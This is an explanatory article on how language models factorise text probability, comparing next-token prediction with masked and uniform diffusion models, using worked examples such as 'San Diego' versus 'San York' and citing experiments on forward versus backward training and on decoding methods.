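# Next-token generation and its alternatives: diffusion language models, joint prediction and world models

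## What does it mean to factorise the probability of a text?

A language model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. People use it mainly to generate new text by sampling according to those probabilities. Most large language models, including those behind well-known chatbots, are autoregressive, which means they generate one small unit at a time and condition each choice on everything before it. Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blanks or noise and fill in or correct many positions over a number of rounds. Both kinds of model estimate a probability distribution over whole texts, but they differ first of all in how they break that distribution into pieces small enough to compute.

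### Tokens, networks and samples

The small units are tokens, usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible texts of two tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten. A probability distribution over whole texts gives each possible text a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. There are too many of these numbers to store, so a model has to compute the ones it needs.

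The network is usually a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions into the vector at each position. The last step converts a vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.5 is picked about half the time.

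A forward pass gives 50,257 numbers for any one position, while the distribution over ten-token texts has about 10⁴⁷. The chain rule of probability connects the two.

### The chain rule

Start with two tokens. The probability that the first is x₁ and the second is x₂ equals the probability of x₁ times the probability of x₂ given x₁, which mathematicians write p(x₂ | x₁). For a third token, treat the first two as a single block and apply the same rule again. Repeating this to the end of the text gives

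p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is a factorisation because it writes the probability of a whole text as a product of simpler probabilities. It is an identity and assumes nothing about the text. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the modelling starts only when a network with adjustable parameters supplies the factors. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that products of conditional probabilities can describe exactly the same set of distributions as a single joint table. Working from left to right therefore does not in itself prevent a model from representing any pattern in language. Even a text whose last word determines its first has exact left-to-right factors, though computing them may be hard.

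The derivation works for any order of the tokens, not only left to right. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) counts K! chain rules for K variables, so a text of ten tokens has 3,628,800. Each factor can also cover a block of several tokens instead of one.

For example, suppose that after "He moved to" only two endings are possible, "San Diego" and "New York", each with probability 0.5 and each two tokens long. The pair of cities comes from *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026). In left-to-right order, the first token is "San" or "New" with probability 0.5 each, and it determines the second. In right-to-left order, the last token is "Diego" or "York" with probability 0.5 each, and it determines the token before it.

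| Ending | Left to right: p(first) × p(second given first) | Right to left: p(second) × p(first given second) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| New York | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| San York | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
| New Diego | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |

Both directions recover the table exactly. The zeros depend on conditioning one token on the other, and a program that samples the two tokens independently will sometimes write "San York". The term "fully factorised" can mislead here. Li and colleagues use it for an output whose tokens are treated as independent, and *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it in the same way, for an approximation that it contrasts with the chain-rule product. The chain rule also factorises the probability, but its product is exact because it keeps the dependence between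 tokens.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Prediction quality in training is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.01 gives 4.605. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses along a text add up to minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among 20 tokens.

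When the text "San Diego" from the table follows "He moved to", a perfect model gives "San" a probability of 0.5 and "Diego" a probability of 1. The losses are 0.693 and 0, so the average is 0.347 and the perplexity is 1.41. A worse model might give "San" 0.4 and "Diego" 0.8. Its losses are 0.916 and 0.223, so the average is 0.570 and the perplexity is 1.77.

The perfect model still has a loss of one bit, or about 0.693 nats, because the choice of city is a coin toss. This unavoidable loss is the entropy of the data. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) write the expected loss as the entropy plus a penalty that vanishes only when the model's distribution matches the true one. The entropy depends on the distribution of texts, not on the order of prediction, so the best achievable loss is the same for every order. In *Probability Consistency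 in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove the matching statement for perplexity by writing each factor as a ratio of two joint probabilities. When the factors are multiplied, everything cancels except the probability of the full text.

The order does change how the loss is distributed along the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written as equations such as 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forward, each factor could be any of nine digits and adds about 2.2 nats of loss, while the answer adds none because the factors determine it. Reading backward, the final 2 comes first and adds 1.91 nats, because twelve of the 81 equations end in 2. Four of those twelve have the answer 12, so the 1 adds 1.10. The second factor could then be any of four digits, so the 4 adds 1.39, and the 3 adds nothing because it is then certain. The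 total is about 4.39 nats in both directions.

### Four separate choices

People who argue about "next-token prediction" often mean four different decisions at once: the factorisation, the training objective, the attention pattern and the decoding procedure. Researchers have varied each one while keeping the others fixed or nearly fixed.

Training the same network on reversed text changes the factorisation. The next-token loss works just as well in this direction, and *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that it has no built-in direction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared the two directions in 1951 with human guessers, who found predicting backward much harder but scored only slightly worse. Neural networks also do slightly worse backward. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of 405-million-parameter models and got a loss of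 2.88 forward and 2.902 backward on English, and 2.788 and 2.862 on French. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, using three model sizes, three orders (forward, backward and scrambled) and three random starts for each combination. The perplexities of the forward and backward models correlated at 0.995 across texts, with the forward models slightly but consistently better. The models trained on scrambled text did far worse.

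Luo and colleagues also criticise earlier comparisons, including the French and English one, for retraining the tokeniser on reversed text, which changes the tokens as well as their order. This criticism doesn't seem to apply to the main experiment in *Arrows of Time*, which used one tokeniser per language and reversed the tokens afterwards. Luo and colleagues also found the small forward advantage in their own stricter set-up, so it is probably real. The chain rule determines what a perfect model could achieve in each order, but only experiments can show how close a particular network gets and how fast.

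The training objective is the score that training optimises. Cross-entropy is the standard choice, but other strictly proper scoring rules are also sound. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a model can get the best average score only by assigning the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, which is twice the probability assigned to the token that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. In the two-city table, a model that assigns "San" its true probability of 0.5 averages 0.5 on the first token, while a model that assigns it 0.8 averages 0.32.

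Cross-entropy became the standard loss because it is the only strictly proper scoring rule that needs just the probability of the observed outcome. The Brier score needs the whole distribution, which is infeasible to compute over entire texts. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) instead applied it token by token, so the distribution covers only the vocabulary. They kept the model and the left-to-right factorisation, changed only the loss, and reported that this can substantially improve translation and summarisation. For the larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they changed the loss only in a final round of instruction tuning, so the result is little evidence about training a large model that way from the start. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) has since extended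 the idea beyond autoregressive models by applying a squared score to models that generate text through continuous vectors.

A model's attention pattern is different from its factorisation, though the two are easily confused. Most autoregressive transformers use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. But left-to-right prediction requires only that the network never receives the token it is predicting or any later token. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, trained a network with the usual next-token loss but let all the tokens so far attend to one another in both directions. Its validation loss was 4.650, against 4.705 for a causal network of the same kind (a perplexity of 104.6 against 110.5).

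Generation is slower without causal attention. With causal attention, the vectors for earlier tokens never change, so the program can store intermediate results and reuse them. Without it, the program must process the whole text again for every new token, and the time for n tokens grows with n³ instead of n². The models were small and the gain was modest, so this result is not a case for dropping causal attention in large systems. It does show that the attention pattern has its own effects, which matters because comparisons between autoregressive and diffusion models usually change the prediction order and the attention pattern together, as Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*. When they kept the causal design and changed only the order, models still learned much faster from left to right than in a fixed random order.

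After training, a decoding procedure turns the model's probabilities into a text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between probabilities before sampling. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel.

These can disagree badly even when the model is perfect. Suppose the table instead gave "New York" a probability of 0.4 and "San Diego", "San Jose" and "San Antonio" 0.2 each. Greedy decoding from left to right would start with "San", at 0.6, and end with a text of probability 0.2, missing the most probable text, "New York". Sampling each token at a temperature of one quarter raises the token probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, which makes "San" more likely still, at about 0.84. Raising the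 probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power and rescaling those instead gives "New York" about 0.84.

Karan and Du tried that whole-text version on real models in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Computing it exactly is infeasible, so they approximated it with a random search that repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft. Without further training, the original models matched, and sometimes beat, versions trained to reason better by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The gain does not appear in every test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. On the 30 problems from 2025, the model solved 13.75 per cent with this method, against 9.58 with ordinary sampling and 13.33 with greedy decoding. The lead over ordinary sampling amounts to little more than one problem. On 90 earlier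 problems, the method did no better than ordinary sampling, at 10 per cent. The share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

When a model has learned to fill blanks in any order, the order becomes a decoding choice. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested several orders by having one such model, LLaDA-2.1-mini, continue 1,000 prompts greedily, one token per step. It used the perplexity of the results under GPT-2 Large as a rough gauge of fluency. The median was 7.56 when the model wrote from left to right, 7.54 when it filled the position it was most confident about first, and 11.64 when it went in random order. Some of that gap may come from greedy decoding, which is sensitive to order even under a perfect model. In the four-city table, greedy decoding picks "San" first when it starts from the left and "York" first when it starts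 from the right.

People often say that diffusion models generate text "all at once". In practice, this means that one forward pass predicts every blank position, and the decoder keeps only some of those predictions (*Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation*, 2026). The network then runs again on the partly filled text, and it typically takes several such rounds to finish a text (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, *Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

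## Why do most language models predict the next token?

An autoregressive model runs its network once for every token it writes, so a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 forward passes. In the basic procedure, each pass must wait for the previous one to finish. Developers accept this because the left-to-right order makes training efficient and the finished system easy to run.

### What the order buys

An autoregressive model computes the exact probability of a text by multiplying the factors of the chain rule, so training can maximise that probability directly. A masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanks, can produce the same text by filling them in many different orders, and the probability of the text is a sum over all of those orders. That sum usually has too many terms to compute, so training uses a bound on the log-probability instead, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026)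 explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*.

A next-token model has to generate text one token at a time, but it can train on every position in a text at once. The training text is already complete, so at each position the network can receive the true preceding tokens instead of its own guesses, a method called teacher forcing. Its prediction of the sixth token then doesn't depend on what it guessed for the fifth. The drawback is that the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

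Causal attention lets a model predict the next token at every position in a text in one forward pass. A causal mask gives later positions an attention weight of zero, so each prediction uses only the tokens before it. For example, the network can process all of "He moved to San Diego" at once, and the prediction after "to" still cannot use "San".

Next-token training scores 999 predictions in one pass over a 1,000-token text, or 1,000 if a start marker precedes the text. Masked training scores only the predictions for hidden tokens. BERT, Google's 2018 masked model, hid 15 per cent of tokens, or 150 predictions per pass. Masked diffusion hides a random share of the tokens, between none and all, and averages 500 predictions per pass. ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* gives this difference in scored predictions as the reason next-token training usually needs less data and compute in practice.

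A masked model can still learn more than half as much from half as many signals, because it gets new prediction problems each time it returns to a 1,000-token text, while an autoregressive model gets the same 1,000. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) points out that the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10³⁰³ ways to choose a set of blanks and one blank to predict. This variety also makes the masked model's task much harder.

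The causal mask also saves computation when the model generates text, because the stored results for earlier tokens stay valid. In each attention layer, those results are two vectors per token, a key and a value. The network compares the newest token's query, another vector, with all the keys so far, and uses the results to weight the values it mixes together. With the keys and values stored in a key-value cache, the program runs the network on one new position at a time. Generating 1,000 tokens this way means processing 1,000 positions, instead of the 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 needed to start over for each token. In a diffusion model whose attention runs in both directions, filling one blank can change the vectors at every other position, which makes the stored keys and values out of date.

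Because of the cache, parallel generation can save little or no arithmetic over autoregressive generation. *Reviser* (2026) gives operation counts for translating 128 tokens into 128 tokens. A model that writes the whole translation in one pass needs 31.19 billion arithmetic operations, and an autoregressive model of the same size with a cache needs 31.04 billion. The parallel model finishes sooner because the autoregressive model makes 128 small passes, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each one.

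Left-to-right generation also works without setting the length of the answer in advance. The vocabulary contains an end token, and the program stops when the model generates it. A basic masked diffusion model starts from a fixed number of blanks, so someone has to choose the length beforehand. Too few blanks cut the answer short, and too many waste computation on text that the program throws away. An autoregressive model also never revises a token, so a chatbot can show each one as soon as it is generated.

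These last advantages don't require generating one token at a time. Block diffusion writes blocks from left to right and uses diffusion inside each block. Kuleshov and colleagues describe how this restores variable-length output and lets the program cache finished blocks. Gemma Diffusion, a Google model, uses blocks of 256 tokens, so it could also stream its output in larger pieces.

### Masks, shuffles and translation

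Next-word prediction with neural networks is older than the transformer. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to predict a word from the few words before it, and the network also learned a vector for each word. After 2017 the transformer made several other training tasks practical, and for a few years it was unclear which would become standard.

BERT predicted hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. After further training on each task, it was very good at classifying text or finding answers in a passage, but it had no ready procedure for writing. XLNet (2019) was designed to combine context from both sides with the chain rule by predicting tokens one at a time in shuffled orders. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of five tokens predicted in the order first, fifth, third, second, fourth. The tokens keep their places in the sentence, so the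 third is predicted from the first and the fifth.

Early work on parallel text generation focused on machine translation, where the source sentence already determines most of the output's meaning and roughly its length. The model in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) predicted how many output words each source word would produce, copied the source word that many times, and then translated all the copies in a single pass.

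"Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank", so a model that picks each word separately can still produce "Danke Dank", the same failure as "San York". Gu and colleagues therefore trained their model on translations written by an autoregressive model, which tends to translate a phrase the same way each time. This raised the score by around 5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

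On an English–German development set, the parallel model took 39 milliseconds per sentence, while the autoregressive model took 408 with greedy decoding and 607 with beam search. The parallel model scored 26.5 BLEU against 29.7 for beam search, and the gap was wider on a larger English–German benchmark, at 17.7 against 23.5. Using the autoregressive model to choose among 100 parallel drafts raised the development score to 28.2, at 257 milliseconds per sentence. Scoring the drafts was fast because an autoregressive model can score a finished text in a single pass, as it does in training. The autoregressive model also supplied the parallel model's training data.

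Researchers soon used BERT's training task, predicting hidden words, to generate text. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a review of the field, describes how Ghazvininejad and colleagues used it to refine a translation over several rounds. Their method, Mask-Predict (2019), fills in every word, then hides the least certain ones and predicts them again. Masked diffusion models now generate text in much the same way. But a request for a story doesn't determine the words or length of the output the way a sentence to translate does.

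Meanwhile, OpenAI's three GPT papers of 2018, 2019 and 2020, which a University of Toronto (2026) lecture compares, all describe transformers that write one token at a time. GPT-3, the 2020 model, could attempt a new task given a few examples in its prompt, whereas BERT needed further training. This probably did more than any perplexity result to make next-token prediction the standard, since one text-writing model could now replace many specialised ones. People in the field were still puzzled, and the blog post *What happened to BERT & T5?* starts from their question of why nobody scaled up BERT if it worked so well.

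### Is left to right special?

The chain rule allows any order, so the preference for left to right has to come from the data, the network or habit. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the small forward advantage in English and French as part of a larger set of experiments, which covered more than 50 combinations of language, network and context length. They compared pairs of forward and backward models that had the same design, training settings and web text, and differed only in token order. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was, with up to 256 tokens of context.

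| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap also grew as the context lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens. It appeared in all eight languages of the main experiments, and in recurrent networks, an older design, once these were large enough. The effect is small enough that, in English, the backward model with 405 million parameters easily beat the forward model with 162 million.

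The gap between forward and backward loss doesn't seem to shrink with scale. Luo and colleagues saw it widen as models grew from 124 to 774 million parameters. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and found that backward loss was 2.1 to 2.4 per cent higher than forward loss.

The gap is harder to explain than to measure. Whole texts have the same entropy in both directions, so the explanation cannot be that, across a whole text, the words before a token carry more information about it, on average, than the words after it. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who trained backward models of up to 7 billion parameters for *LEDOM*, suggest that they do. The gap is also not explained just by the fact that English is easy to tell from reversed English, a difference that *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language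 Models* measures formally.

Papadopoulos and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on how hard the computation is. They trained models on strings containing two prime numbers below 100,000 and their product. A model reading forward has to multiply, while one reading backward has to factorise, which is much harder. The forward model's loss ended about 4.6 nats above the minimum and the backward model's about 12.4. For ordinary language, they conjecture that people pass on languages whose rules are simple in the direction of speech, and that the inverse of a simple rule tends to be more complicated. Small experiments with artificial languages fit this idea, but nobody has found the rules in English that would confirm it.

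Another possibility is that the transformer architecture itself makes one direction easier to learn. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) tested this with 40,000 pairs of random strings. When five strings shared the same partner, a small transformer learned to predict the partner from each of the five far better than it learned the reverse, even after subtracting the unavoidable loss. The difference was 1.16 nats, against 0.22 for a simpler network. With one-to-one pairs there was no difference, so the transformer's difficulty was with inputs that have several correct outputs. Both tasks ran left to right, so the result is only weak evidence about reading direction, and the gap nearly vanished when training started from a pretrained GPT-2.

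Results on tasks are more mixed than results on loss. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, backward models beat forward models on four of eleven multiple-choice benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, against 25.0 for the forward model. On HellaSwag, which tests the ability to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, it scored 49.2 against 71.6. Some of the backward models' wins may be due to the scoring method, because the forward model rated each answer given the question, while the backward model rated the question given each answer, which avoids penalising an answer for unusual wording.

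Yin and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter backward model solved 1.2 per cent of programming problems, while its forward counterpart solved 13.4 per cent. Their prompts reversed the word order within each question and answer but still put the question first. In reversed text the answer would normally come first, so the test probably underestimated the backward model's ability.

Predicting tokens in a shuffled order hurts performance far more than predicting them in reverse. Kim and colleagues trained causal transformers on fixed random orders and found them worse than left-to-right models across a range of training budgets. The closer the order was to left to right, the smaller the gap. They also tested a masked diffusion model that had been trained on all orders equally. Its loss was 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in partly shuffled orders and 3.245 in random ones, so left-to-right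 order worked better even though training hadn't favoured it. Backward prediction, which keeps neighbouring words together, is at most a few per cent worse than forward prediction. This suggests that most of the benefit of left-to-right order comes from working through adjacent words, and a little from going forward.

### A better method, or an entrenched one?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the concept to language models and warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion.

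As stated, the warning doesn't hold, because most diffusion language models are transformers and run on the same chips. Entrenchment is more plausible in the software for running models, which is built to cache earlier tokens that never change, in reinforcement learning methods, many of which need the probability of a text, and above all in the trained models. Google built Gemma Diffusion from an existing autoregressive Gemma model, and NVIDIA also built its Nemotron Diffusion models from autoregressive ones, according to Kuleshov and colleagues. LLaDA, by contrast, was trained from scratch. The conversions show that the earlier investment is valuable, but also that it locks developers in less than it seems to, since they can carry much of it over to a different way of generating text.

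How researchers measured performance may have mattered as much as the resources they had. Sander Dieleman, who has built diffusion models for both text and images, suggests in *Continuous diffusion language models* that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 shifted research on text diffusion from theoretical appeal towards raw performance. Researchers then usually compared models by the perplexity they reached with a given amount of training compute, and one early diffusion model needed 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same perplexity. Few people yet considered the compute needed to run a model after training. Dieleman calls this account highly speculative, and it is mainly about why work on continuous diffusion, one branch of diffusion research, slowed.

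Entrenchment cannot explain why next-token prediction first pulled ahead. In 2019 BERT was at least as well established as GPT, and researchers working on non-autoregressive translation had the same chips and much the same code as their autoregressive rivals. Next-token prediction had the advantages of more training signals per pass, an exact likelihood and an order that suits language. Entrenchment better explains why so few groups have since trained a large alternative from scratch. Speed is also becoming more important in comparing the methods, because models now write long chains of thought before they answer, and with next-token prediction every token adds another pass to the wait.

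## How does a diffusion language model write a text?

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text. In training, a fixed procedure called the forward process replaces some tokens in a real text, and the network learns to predict the originals. To write something new, the program starts from a fully damaged sequence and repairs it over several denoising steps. Each step runs the network once and then updates the sequence. Masked diffusion replaces tokens with a mask symbol, which marks a blank, while uniform diffusion replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. Continuous diffusion instead adds numerical noise to vectors that represent the tokens.

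Most current models go back to D3PM, a framework that Jacob Austin and colleagues published in 2021. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) treats D3PM and multinomial diffusion, a similar framework from the same year, as the starting point for nearly all later work. D3PM describes the damage with a table that gives the probability of each token turning into each other token in one step, so masking and random replacement are two ways of filling in the same table. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) dropped the general table and kept only masking. With a more modern network and better training code, its model, MDLM, came within 15 to 25 per cent of autoregressive perplexity. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma, which Google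 DeepMind released in 2026, uses uniform diffusion instead.

### Predicting the blanks

A single number t, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage in masked diffusion. The forward process masks each token with probability t, independently of the others, so the text is intact at t = 0 and entirely blank at t = 1. For each training text, the program draws t at random from this range, applies the masks and runs the network once. The network returns a probability for every vocabulary token at every blank. It has no causal mask, because the words after a blank can be as useful as the words before it. The loss is

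(1/t) × the sum, over all masked positions, of −log p(original token | partly masked text)

and training minimises its average over texts, values of t and choices of mask.

The factor 1/t stops heavily masked texts from dominating the loss. In a 1,000-token text, t = 0.1 gives about 100 blanks that each count ten times, and t = 0.8 gives about 800 that each count 1.25 times, so the total weight is about 1,000 in both cases. BERT learned the same kind of prediction, but at a fixed masking rate. Nie and colleagues stress that varying the rate from 0 to 1 turns the exercise into a model of whole texts, with a loss that bounds their probability.

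The weight is 1/t only for the linear schedule, in which the masking rate (the expected share of blanks) equals t. Other schedules raise the masking rate faster or more slowly at first and have different weights. Sahoo and colleagues show that the total loss is the same for every schedule, because changing the schedule only changes which value of t corresponds to each masking rate.

Early models also gave the network t as an extra input. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that masked diffusion doesn't need it, because the right probabilities for a blank depend on the visible tokens, not on t. When they removed t from SEDD, an earlier diffusion model of about GPT-2's size, and kept the loss the same, perplexity fell from 41.84 to 38.83 on Wikipedia text and from 50.92 to 49.57 on LAMBADA,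 a set of passages from novels.

### The same loss as prediction in random order

The masked diffusion loss equals the loss of an autoregressive model averaged over all possible orders of predicting the tokens. A two-token example shows why. Suppose the text is "San Diego", following the prompt "He moved to", which always stays visible. The forward process can produce three patterns that contain a blank, by masking "San", "Diego" or both.

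| Masked | Probability | After the factor 1/t | Averaged over t | Predictions in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "San" only | t(1 − t) | 1 − t | ½ | "San" given "Diego" |
| "Diego" only | t(1 − t) | 1 − t | ½ | "Diego" given "San" |
| Both | t² | t | ½ | "San" alone, "Diego" alone |

Each of the four predictions has a weight of one half. The losses for "San" alone and for "Diego" given "San" add up to the left-to-right loss, and the losses for "Diego" alone and for "San" given "Diego" add up to the right-to-left loss. The total loss is therefore the average of the left-to-right and right-to-left losses.

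The general case works in the same way. In a text of L tokens, a particular set of k blanks appears with probability tᵏ(1 − t)ᴸ⁻ᵏ. Dividing this by t and averaging over all values of t gives (k − 1)!(L − k)!/L!, which is 1/k divided by the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. If a model instead predicts the tokens one at a time in random order, every set of k positions is equally likely to be the one left when k tokens remain, and each token in that set is equally likely to come next. The chance of making a particular prediction from a particular set of visible tokens is therefore also (k − 1)!(L − k)!/L!, so the two losses contain the same predictions with the same weights.

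*Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021) had already derived this link, and Ou and colleagues extended it to the other losses in use. They tested this by training the same small network with four losses that are equal in theory. The perplexities on the Wikipedia text ranged from 38.26 to 39.98. They attributed the differences to noise in the training signal, since each loss estimates the same average from different random samples.

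Averaging over orders also makes the training loss an upper bound on the true loss. Suppose an imperfect model gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.5 from left to right but 0.2 from right to left. If it picks one of the two orders at random, it writes "San Diego" with probability 0.35, for a true loss of 1.050. The training loss is the average of the two separate losses, 1.151. By Jensen's inequality, this average can never be lower than the loss of the average probability. The training loss equals the true loss only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order. A perfect model does, but a single network that approximates all the orders at once generally doesn't, so a perplexity computed from the training loss makes a masked diffusion model look somewhat worse than it is.

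In terms of its loss, masked diffusion is therefore autoregressive modelling without a fixed order. In practice, it differs in that one network has to learn every order, attention runs in both directions, and the program may fill several blanks per step. The equivalence does not cover filling several blanks at once, because the loss corresponds to infinitely many tiny steps, in which no two blanks fill at the same moment. With fewer steps, the program samples several tokens independently of each other, given the current sequence, so the result is only an approximation.

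### From blanks to a sentence

The decoding procedure that matches the theory lowers t from 1 to 0 in steps. In a step from t to a smaller value s, each blank stays blank with probability s/t. Otherwise, the program fills it with a token sampled from the network's prediction. With four equal steps, s/t is 3/4, then 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so each step fills about a quarter of the text, at positions chosen purely at random.

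In practice, most programs use confidence to choose which positions to fill. LLaDA's program predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the others again. *MDPO* (2025) reports that this does significantly better than random selection on practical tasks. It also departs from the random orders used in the loss.

Suppose a prompt asks for a six-token sentence about a museum's opening hours. The program keeps every prediction with a probability of at least 0.8, or only the most probable one if none is that high. The table shows the most probable token at each position, with invented probabilities.

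| Position | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The, 0.95 (keep) | The | The |
| 2 | museum, 0.90 (keep) | museum | museum |
| 3 | opens, 0.52 | opens, 0.55 (keep) | opens |
| 4 | at, 0.85 (keep) | at | at |
| 5 | five, 0.30 | five, 0.31 | nine, 0.50 (keep) |
| 6 | full stop, 0.97 (keep) | full stop | full stop |

In the first two passes, "closes" still has a probability of about 0.4 as the verb. Museums often close at five, so "five" is the most probable hour even though "opens" is the most probable verb. Once "opens" is in place, "nine" becomes the most probable hour, and the finished sentence is "The museum opens at nine." If the model had kept every prediction from the first pass, it would have written "The museum opens at five."

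The example takes three passes for six tokens. Each position changes only once, from a blank to its final token, so a 1,000-token text can give the network at most 1,000 different inputs, however many steps the program uses. When a step fills no blanks, a network that doesn't take t as an input would return the same output, so the program can reuse the last one. By a formula that Ou and colleagues derive, generating a 1,000-token text in 10,000 steps then takes about 952 forward passes on average.

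### Changing a token after choosing it

Plain masked diffusion cannot change "opens" once it has chosen it. The forward process only turns tokens into blanks, so every visible token in training is correct, and the network is not trained to correct wrong ones. MDLM explicitly copies visible tokens to the output. A wrong word chosen early therefore stays in the text, and every later prediction depends on it.

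One remedy is remasking, which turns some of the chosen tokens back into blanks so that the network can predict them again with more context. Nie and colleagues also use the word for masking predictions that a step has just rejected. *MDPO* points out that under LLaDA's rule a token stays fixed once it has survived its first step. It instead records the highest confidence that each position has reached so far and masks the positions with the lowest records, including those already filled. A token chosen with a confidence of 0.55 can then be masked again after other positions have reached 0.9. This change consistently improved LLaDA's results, even without further training. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, other developers fine-tune the network to overwrite visible tokens directly.

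Remasking also removes the limit on how many denoising steps are useful, since a position can change many times. A developer can then use more computation on a text of the same length by running more steps.

Uniform diffusion allows any token to change in any step of generation. With probability t, the forward process replaces a token with one drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The draw can land on the original, so the original appears with probability 1 − t + t/V, and every other token appears with probability t/V. At t = 1 the sequence is pure noise. Nothing in the damaged text marks which tokens are wrong, so the network has to predict the original token at every position, including those that are already correct. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes how the company's model replaces an earlier token with a new random one and tries again when new context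 makes that token improbable.

Random tokens are usually easy to recognise. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so a random draw rarely lands on any particular one. At a noise level of 0.5, if a token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging in its position given the rest of the text, it is 99.6 per cent likely to be the original by Bayes' rule. If that chance is one in ten million, the figure drops to 2.6 per cent.

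A model's own mistakes are harder to recognise than random tokens because they were plausible enough for the model to generate, so training on random noise prepares it imperfectly to correct them. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the general problem that standard training uses sequences produced by the forward process, not the ones the model will produce when it writes. Training on the model's own output removes this mismatch but takes a lot of compute, so developers leave it for a final stage.

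Uniform diffusion also tends to have higher, and therefore worse, perplexity. In the comparison by Ou and colleagues, the small uniform version of SEDD scored 50.27 on the Wikipedia text and 65.40 on LAMBADA, while the basic masked version scored 44.75 and 52.21. Some researchers combine the two methods, masking some tokens and randomly replacing others. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) gives the ability to revise as a key motive for these hybrids.

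### Blocks, length and the cache

LLaDA works on a whole answer at once, so the user has to set the answer's length in advance. Nie and colleagues padded short answers with end tokens during fine-tuning, so the model learned to fill surplus positions with them. The program then deletes these tokens. The researchers found that the results depended little on the chosen length.

LLaDA can also write from left to right in blocks, finishing each block before it starts the next. This changes only the decoding order and doesn't make a key-value cache possible, because the finished tokens still attend to the blanks in later blocks.

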